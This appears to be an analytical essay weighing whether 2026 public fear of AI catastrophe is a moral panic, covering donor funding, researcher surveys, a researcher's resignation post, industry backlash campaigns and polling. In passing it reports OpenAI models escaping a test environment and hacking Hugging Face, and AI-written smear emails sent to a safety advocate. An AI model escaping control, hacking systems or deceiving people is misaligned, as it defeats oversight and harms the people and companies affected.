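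Open Philanthropy replied that AI has enormous potential as well as "unprecedented risks", and that it supports nonpartisan work to manage them. Matthew Adelstein, a college student who writes a blog about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, not the dangers that the billionaires talk about. If he is right, the donors' money has either caused very little of the public's distrust or caused distrust about the wrong dangers.

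Adelstein added that when some wealthy people agree that a risk is serious, that "isn't an argument against it". This is correct, because money can explain how far a claim has spread but not whether it is true.

A stronger version of the complaint is that donors can influence who becomes an expert. Weiss-Blatt quotes a report on the safety movement's mistakes, which found that the movement favors people already concerned about AI risk when it gives out jobs and grants. If so, a consensus among safety researchers is weaker evidence than it looks, because a sceptic might never have been hired. The remedy is to ask people whose careers don't depend on those donors.

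### Are the companies staging it?

Many critics on the left suspect the AI companies instead. Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that talk of apocalypse or redemption distracts people from data centers and AI weapons while executives get rich. The suspicion extends beyond the left. The computer scientist Andrew Ng writes in *The Psychology of AI Doom* (The Batch, 2025) that companies training large models have pushed governments to burden their competitors, and that a few entrepreneurs have used the supposed dangers of their technology to attract investors.

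Sacks thinks outsiders are paying to turn the public against the industry, whereas Lennard and Ng think people in the industry benefit from fear of AI catastrophe.

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (October 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who takes the danger seriously, responds to three versions of the second theory. Companies might warn of catastrophe to advertise their products, since an AI powerful enough to kill everyone would also seem capable of office work. They might want to distract people from present harms, or they might want regulatory capture, meaning rules that only a few big companies can satisfy. Alexander calls all three versions "clearly false" and adds that they would be incredibly dumb as corporate plots.

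His best evidence is that Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was discussing the risks of superintelligence when he had no job in technology. In October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, Amodei took part in a long debate with Yudkowsky on the subject. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he worried about companies racing each other and neglecting safety. He also hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested that the labs form a coalition to avoid a catastrophic race. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win.

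This history makes it very hard to believe that Amodei made up the fear to sell a product. But it doesn't rule out regulatory capture. A sincere man can favor rules that suit his company, and may find it easier to believe in them for that reason. Andreessen's model requires only that someone profits, and that person can also sincerely believe in the danger.

Alexander also argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, have both warned of catastrophe. Alexander says that neither was affiliated with a major AI company, even though he has just explained that Hinton quit a job at Google. The third winner, Yann LeCun, isn't worried. Alexander mentions that LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company, although the rest of his essay objects to that sort of remark about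 motives.

The alarm is harder to dismiss as marketing when it comes from people who risked or gave up money by leaving AI companies. Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, probably giving up millions. Their willingness to lose money doesn't prove that AI is dangerous.

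### What AI researchers say when asked

Alexander also cites a survey that includes many researchers who aren't famous. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the 2024 round of a series that began in 2016. The respondents had published at leading AI venues, and according to Alexander, most were academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would wipe out humanity or do something comparably bad, such as permanently taking power away from people. And 72 percent wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority.

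Weiss-Blatt had attacked the 2022 round of the survey in April 2023. She pointed out that only 17 percent of the researchers contacted had responded, and that only 149 of the 738 respondents had answered the main extinction question. She quoted the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's observation that just 81 people had put the probability at 10 percent or higher, which campaigners had turned into "half" of AI researchers. Weiss-Blatt also objected that the question was vague and had no time limit, and that AI Impacts had received money from effective altruist donors and was financially sponsored by Yudkowsky's institute.

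Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, answers most of this in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Few people skipped the extinction questions. The survey randomly assigned respondents to different versions, so each version had a smaller but still representative group. In 2023, AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers, and 2,778, or 15 percent, responded. The invitation didn't mention risk, and 95 percent of those who answered anything reached the end, so the extinction questions can't have driven many people away.

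That still leaves the 85 percent who never took part. Grace's best reply is a check on whether worried people were overrepresented in the survey. Among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median estimate was 5 percent, the same as for all respondents. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a similar question to a self-selected audience at a Harvard event. Their average estimate before it started was 50.5 percent, compared with 16.2 percent among researchers in 2023.

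But Grace's check also makes the survey less impressive as a forecast. If people who have barely considered the question give the same answer as everyone else, the answer probably doesn't rest on much analysis. Grace herself calls the numbers rough estimates and says there is little reason to think them highly reliable. The answer also depends on the wording, since in 2023 the median was 5 percent for most versions of the question and 10 percent for one.

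Another survey, Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports that only 3 percent of researchers named an existential threat as their greatest worry, behind misuse, misinformation and jobs. This doesn't contradict the first survey, because someone can think that AI has a 5 percent chance of ending humanity and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. Together, the two surveys suggest that extinction isn't most AI researchers' main worry, but that a great many won't rule it out. That is enough to refute the idea that only paid doomers and chief executives take the risk seriously.

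### Money on the other side

The accusers have financial interests too. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies and has paid to influence the rules those companies face. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes a super PAC, a group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections. It started with more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and Brockman, and Hashim writes that it aimed to "discourage AI regulation".

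Baptists and Bootleggers describes this campaign rather well. The Baptists are libertarians who sincerely believe that regulation will stifle a wonderful technology, and the Bootleggers are investors who would profit from weaker rules. ITIF and its funders deserve the same suspicion. But none of this refutes Andreessen's arguments or the tech panic cycle, just as Coefficient Giving's grants don't refute Yudkowsky.

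Brockman's donation also counts against the theory that AI companies stage the fear to get themselves regulated. If that were OpenAI's plan, its president would be unlikely to help fund a campaign against regulation. The companies, and sometimes the people within one company, seem to want different things.

Safety groups now put money into elections too, so it is out of date to picture them as poor opponents of a rich industry. Hashim and Irwin report that by October 2026, super PACs favoring AI safety had become a major source of election money, while Leading the Future had gone a whole quarter without a new donation.

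Much of the safety movement's future money may come from the AI industry. Stan writes that the next wave of funding, estimated at $40 billion a year, depends on two AI companies listing on the stock market. Connor Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has already grown too close to the companies. This conflict of interest is more worrying than the one Sacks describes, because it would give safety groups a reason to go easy on the companies they are supposed to warn about.

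## Do the public and political reactions behave like a panic?

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. In the thread he accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of racing toward self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". More senior people had given similar warnings to far fewer readers. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that Jan Leike's post about resigning from OpenAI drew 6.1 million views in May 2024, and that Mrinank Sharma's about leaving Anthropic drew about 1 million in February 2026. Coxon's had 173 million by 25 September.

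Coxon's colleagues made the story bigger. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent and said the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under control. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a blog post, quotes Amodei, the chief executive, as writing "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him" before publishing a plan to keep building. Within about two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development, and a former British Treasury minister wanted an international treaty on superintelligence.

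Axios called all this an "online panic". No earlier warning about AI had provoked a comparable reaction, so this is where the fear of AI catastrophe should behave like a moral panic, if it ever does.

### Was the alarm orchestrated?

Some critics thought the story had spread too fast to be spontaneous. In *The Birth of a Panic*, a column for the conservative site PJ Media, Thorne (2026) suggested that somebody had orchestrated it. Thorne also placed it among "successive waves of hysteria" about things like climate change, nuclear energy and COVID. But COVID killed millions of people, so being on that list is weak evidence that a danger is imaginary.

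In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2026) makes a better case by looking into Coxon's past. In 2021 Coxon held a fellowship at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that has reportedly taken effective altruist money. In 2022 he reportedly received a $20,159 scholarship from Good Ventures, the foundation of Coefficient Giving's main donors, though Goertzel calls the exact figure "online gossip". Goertzel concludes that Coxon was a doomer before he trained a model at a big lab, and didn't become one because of what he saw there.

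This is useful background, and reporters should have included it. Weiss-Blatt means this kind of background when she tells journalists to ask what frameworks shaped a warning. But Goertzel grants that Coxon's fears seem heartfelt. Coxon says in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left before any of his equity vested and so has nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation.

The timing suggests some planning. The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria* notes that *The Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive about the resignation just before 8 p.m. Eastern the same evening, so Coxon had probably talked to the newspaper beforehand. MindStudio's *The Anthropic Whistleblower Post* adds that staff at AI policy nonprofits reposted him within minutes, though the article gets Coxon's surname wrong, so its timings need checking. Neither the early contact nor the fast reposts would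 be very surprising, because people who quit in protest often line up a reporter first, and people who work on AI policy tend to repost news about it.

The newsletter Obsolete replies, half-jokingly, that if a fake grassroots campaign could get 100 million views in a day, the AI industry would have a better image. This is a fairly good argument that the response wasn't faked, although it doesn't rule out a planned launch. The evidence fits a sincere man who prepared his announcement, had allies who quickly shared it, and got a much bigger response than any of them could have arranged.

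### The organized backlash

The attacks on Coxon and his allies also arrived quickly. Tyler Johnston works at the Midas Project, a group that investigates AI companies and publishes Model Republic. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) collected more than 10,000 tweets with keyword searches and identified dozens of accounts attacking safety advocates. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or tying AI safety to the "woke left". All nine spiked immediately after Coxon's resignation. The most vocal accounts included those of the White House, Andreessen Horowitz and Leading the Future, a super PAC that the firm helps fund.

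Johnston concedes that some of the most frequent posters had no known ties to the industry, and that safety groups are well funded too. He searched for accounts that attacked safety advocates, so his sample can't show what share of all the criticism came from the industry. The spike doesn't prove coordination either, since Coxon's critics and friends were all responding to the same news. Johnston does show that groups with an obvious stake in avoiding regulation amplified the attacks.

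Copied text is better evidence of coordination. Johnston's *Another AI bill, another suspiciously coordinated influencer campaign* describes how more than a dozen conservative accounts attacked the AI OVERWATCH Act within 27 hours of one another. Their posts were almost identical, and two contained the same typo, which people writing independently would be unlikely to share.

Another case involved a reporter who apparently didn't exist. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) reports that "Michael Chen", supposedly from a news site called The Wire by Acutus, emailed loaded questions to Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode. Johnston concluded that AI had probably written the email. PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* says that Model Republic's evidence points to OpenAI as the site's likely backer. That link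 remains a suspicion, and PauseAI isn't a neutral source, since it campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI and the site had attacked it.

Safety groups buy attention as well. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that all the videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British safety nonprofit, together got just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with a YouTube creator got 1.6 million, and a sponsored episode of the science show SciShow got 1.8 million. ControlAI paid for most of its audience. But Coxon's audience was about a hundred times larger than either of those audiences, and nobody has shown that anyone paid for it.

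### Concern

Americans became more anxious about AI in 2026, but much of that anxiety was about data centers. Lichtenberg cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 64 percent of respondents said it was not "a good thing to build data centers at a rapid rate", and 77 percent worried about higher electricity rates. In other polls, at least 71 percent opposed a data center near them, which made data centers less popular than nuclear plants.

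Coxon's post did draw attention to the larger danger. Johnston cites polling by Blue Rose Research suggesting that AI's prominence in people's minds rose more in a week than in the previous year. However, people can notice an issue without fearing it. View counts are even weaker evidence of fear, because one person can account for many views. Axios' *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat* (2026) also describes X as increasingly a meeting place for Silicon Valley's "AI obsessives".

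Other evidence suggests that warning people about extinction does little to motivate them to act. The LessWrong post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a randomized, preregistered study of how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about various harms from AI. Human extinction was the least effective message, scoring 14 out of 100. The post also compares PauseAI's biggest protest, which drew about 300 people in London in February 2026, with a petition against a data center in a small Pennsylvania town, which collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because signing a petition is much easier than going to a protest, but 300 people is still a very small turnout for a mass panic.

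Weiss-Blatt has likewise argued that warnings of extinction leave the public unmoved. If she is right, the public can't also be in a panic about extinction. She could say that only politicians, journalists and AI researchers are panicking, which is coherent but a much narrower charge than Andreessen's. Or she could say that people are terrified but do nothing because they feel powerless. That is possible, since willingness to act isn't a measure of fear, but then the British study doesn't show that anyone is unmoved.

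Critics such as Lennard have a different worry, that extinction stories distract people from the harms AI does now. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasized its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which already concerned them much more.

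This is good evidence against the distraction theory as it applies to ordinary readers' worries. It is weaker evidence about newspapers and legislatures, because a front page or a Senate hearing has limited room, so one subject can push out another even if nobody's feelings change.

### Consensus

The strongest sign of consensus comes from inside the industry. In July 2026, after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped from a closed test environment, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Lichtenberg reports that the signatories included co-founders of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist. After Coxon resigned, Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk all endorsed developing ways to pace the technology. Outside the industry, Cruz and Sanders, who rarely agree, both sounded alarmed.

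But Johnston reports that President Trump called fears of AI "taking over the World" a "HOAX", and that the White House reposted a Pentagon account's declaration that America wants "Americanism, not effective altruism". In September 2026 the American establishment was openly divided over AI, whereas the British establishment had largely agreed about the Mods and Rockers.

Disbelief was also common among people who disliked Trump. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes educated people who dismissed AI safety concerns almost entirely. When OpenAI lost control of some of its models, they hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI took several days to notice, and law enforcement got involved, yet some of these people thought the hack was a marketing stunt. So many people regard the danger as advertising that it lacks the broad agreement Goode and Ben-Yehuda's checklist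 requires.

### Hostility

In April 2026 somebody attacked Sam Altman's home with a firebomb, and people immediately argued about whether the doomers' rhetoric was to blame. The Acutus site accused safety advocates of "anti-technology extremism". PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack" and all other violence and intimidation.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* traces the attack to the same "doomer" writings that inspired Altman to found OpenAI. It reports that people in AI safety rebuked the attacker, while some ordinary opponents of AI celebrated. It argues that a small technical community warned of the danger before building a popular movement that could turn people's fear and anger into political action, and that violence may have been a foreseeable result.

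If that is right, people who warn of extinction bear some responsibility for how they do it, and they should say loudly and often that violence won't help. Their warnings could still be true. One attacker also doesn't amount to a public turning on a set of villains, although the celebrations are an ugly sign that some of the public had picked a villain.

Safety advocates fit Cohen's role of folk devil better than AI executives do. They are a small group with odd beliefs, and in September 2026 the White House, investors and many people online denounced them as cultists, extremists or agents of the left. Their wealthy donors make them less helpless than the mods and rockers Cohen studied, but the hostility toward them looks at least as much like a moral panic as the hostility toward people who build AI.

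### Volatility

The alarm rose suddenly. Coxon's post had 115 million views within a day, 169 million by 13 September and 173 million by 25 September, so it gained only about 4 million in the last twelve days. Most posts get little attention after a week, though, and Johnston reports that weeks of serious press coverage followed this one.

Lichtenberg suggests that an "availability cascade" may explain the sudden growth. In this process, described by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, people find a claim more plausible simply because they keep hearing it, and so they repeat it to others. Something as trivial as a well-timed post or a repost from the right account can start a cascade. But true claims can spread this way as easily as false ones, so neither the size of Coxon's audience nor the speed with which he gained it is evidence of whether he is right.

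People also had a more obvious reason to become alarmed in the summer of 2026, because AI systems had started breaking into companies. Fear that rises suddenly after an alarming event may be excessive, but its suddenness doesn't show that it is.

A volatile panic should also die down quickly. Attention to the risk of extinction from AI has come in bursts since 2023, around Hinton's departure from Google, the resignations at OpenAI in 2024, Sharma's post and the July letter. Each burst faded, but attention returned, and the latest burst was by far the biggest. Coxon posted only in September 2026, so it is too early to say whether this fear will fade for good, as the tech panic cycle predicts.

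### Disproportionality

Some of the reaction was excessive no matter how dangerous AI is. Firebombing a house makes nobody safer from AI. False reporting is excessive too. In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, Bode (2026) complains of weeks of press reports that AI had become as aware as a person and was about to wipe out humanity, and any outlet that reported this was wrong. But Coxon had made a different claim, that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger's estimate shows that at least some of them take the possibility seriously.

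The public may also have misread the estimates. Axios compares Hubinger's figure to Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The comparison shows why people were horrified, but engineers can base an estimate for an aircraft on tests and a long record of flights. A researcher's 10 percent for extinction may mostly reflect how little anyone knows. A reader who takes it for a measured failure rate will be more confident about the danger than the researcher is.

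Whether the reaction as a whole was out of proportion still depends on how likely the catastrophe is. Suppose the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade is 10 percent. With about 8 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths (the number who would die multiplied by the chance of it happening) is 800 million, and a proposed ban and a briefing for senators seem an almost negligent response. If the chance is one in a million, the expected number is 8,000, and reasonable people could disagree about how much of the Senate's time the problem deserves. If it is one in a billion, the expected number is 8, and the reaction was absurdly out of proportion.

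The reaction is the same in all three cases, so counting tweets or hearings can't show whether it is a panic. Andreessen, who thinks the danger is close to nil, will see a panic in almost any response, while Hubinger could see complacency in the same response. When the chances are tiny, a critic can fairly distrust the arithmetic, because nobody knows how to tell one in a million from one in a billion here, and multiplying a tiny guess by 8 billion people could justify alarm about nearly anything. But Hubinger's estimate is 10 percent, and to show that he is overreacting, a critic has to explain why that is much too high.
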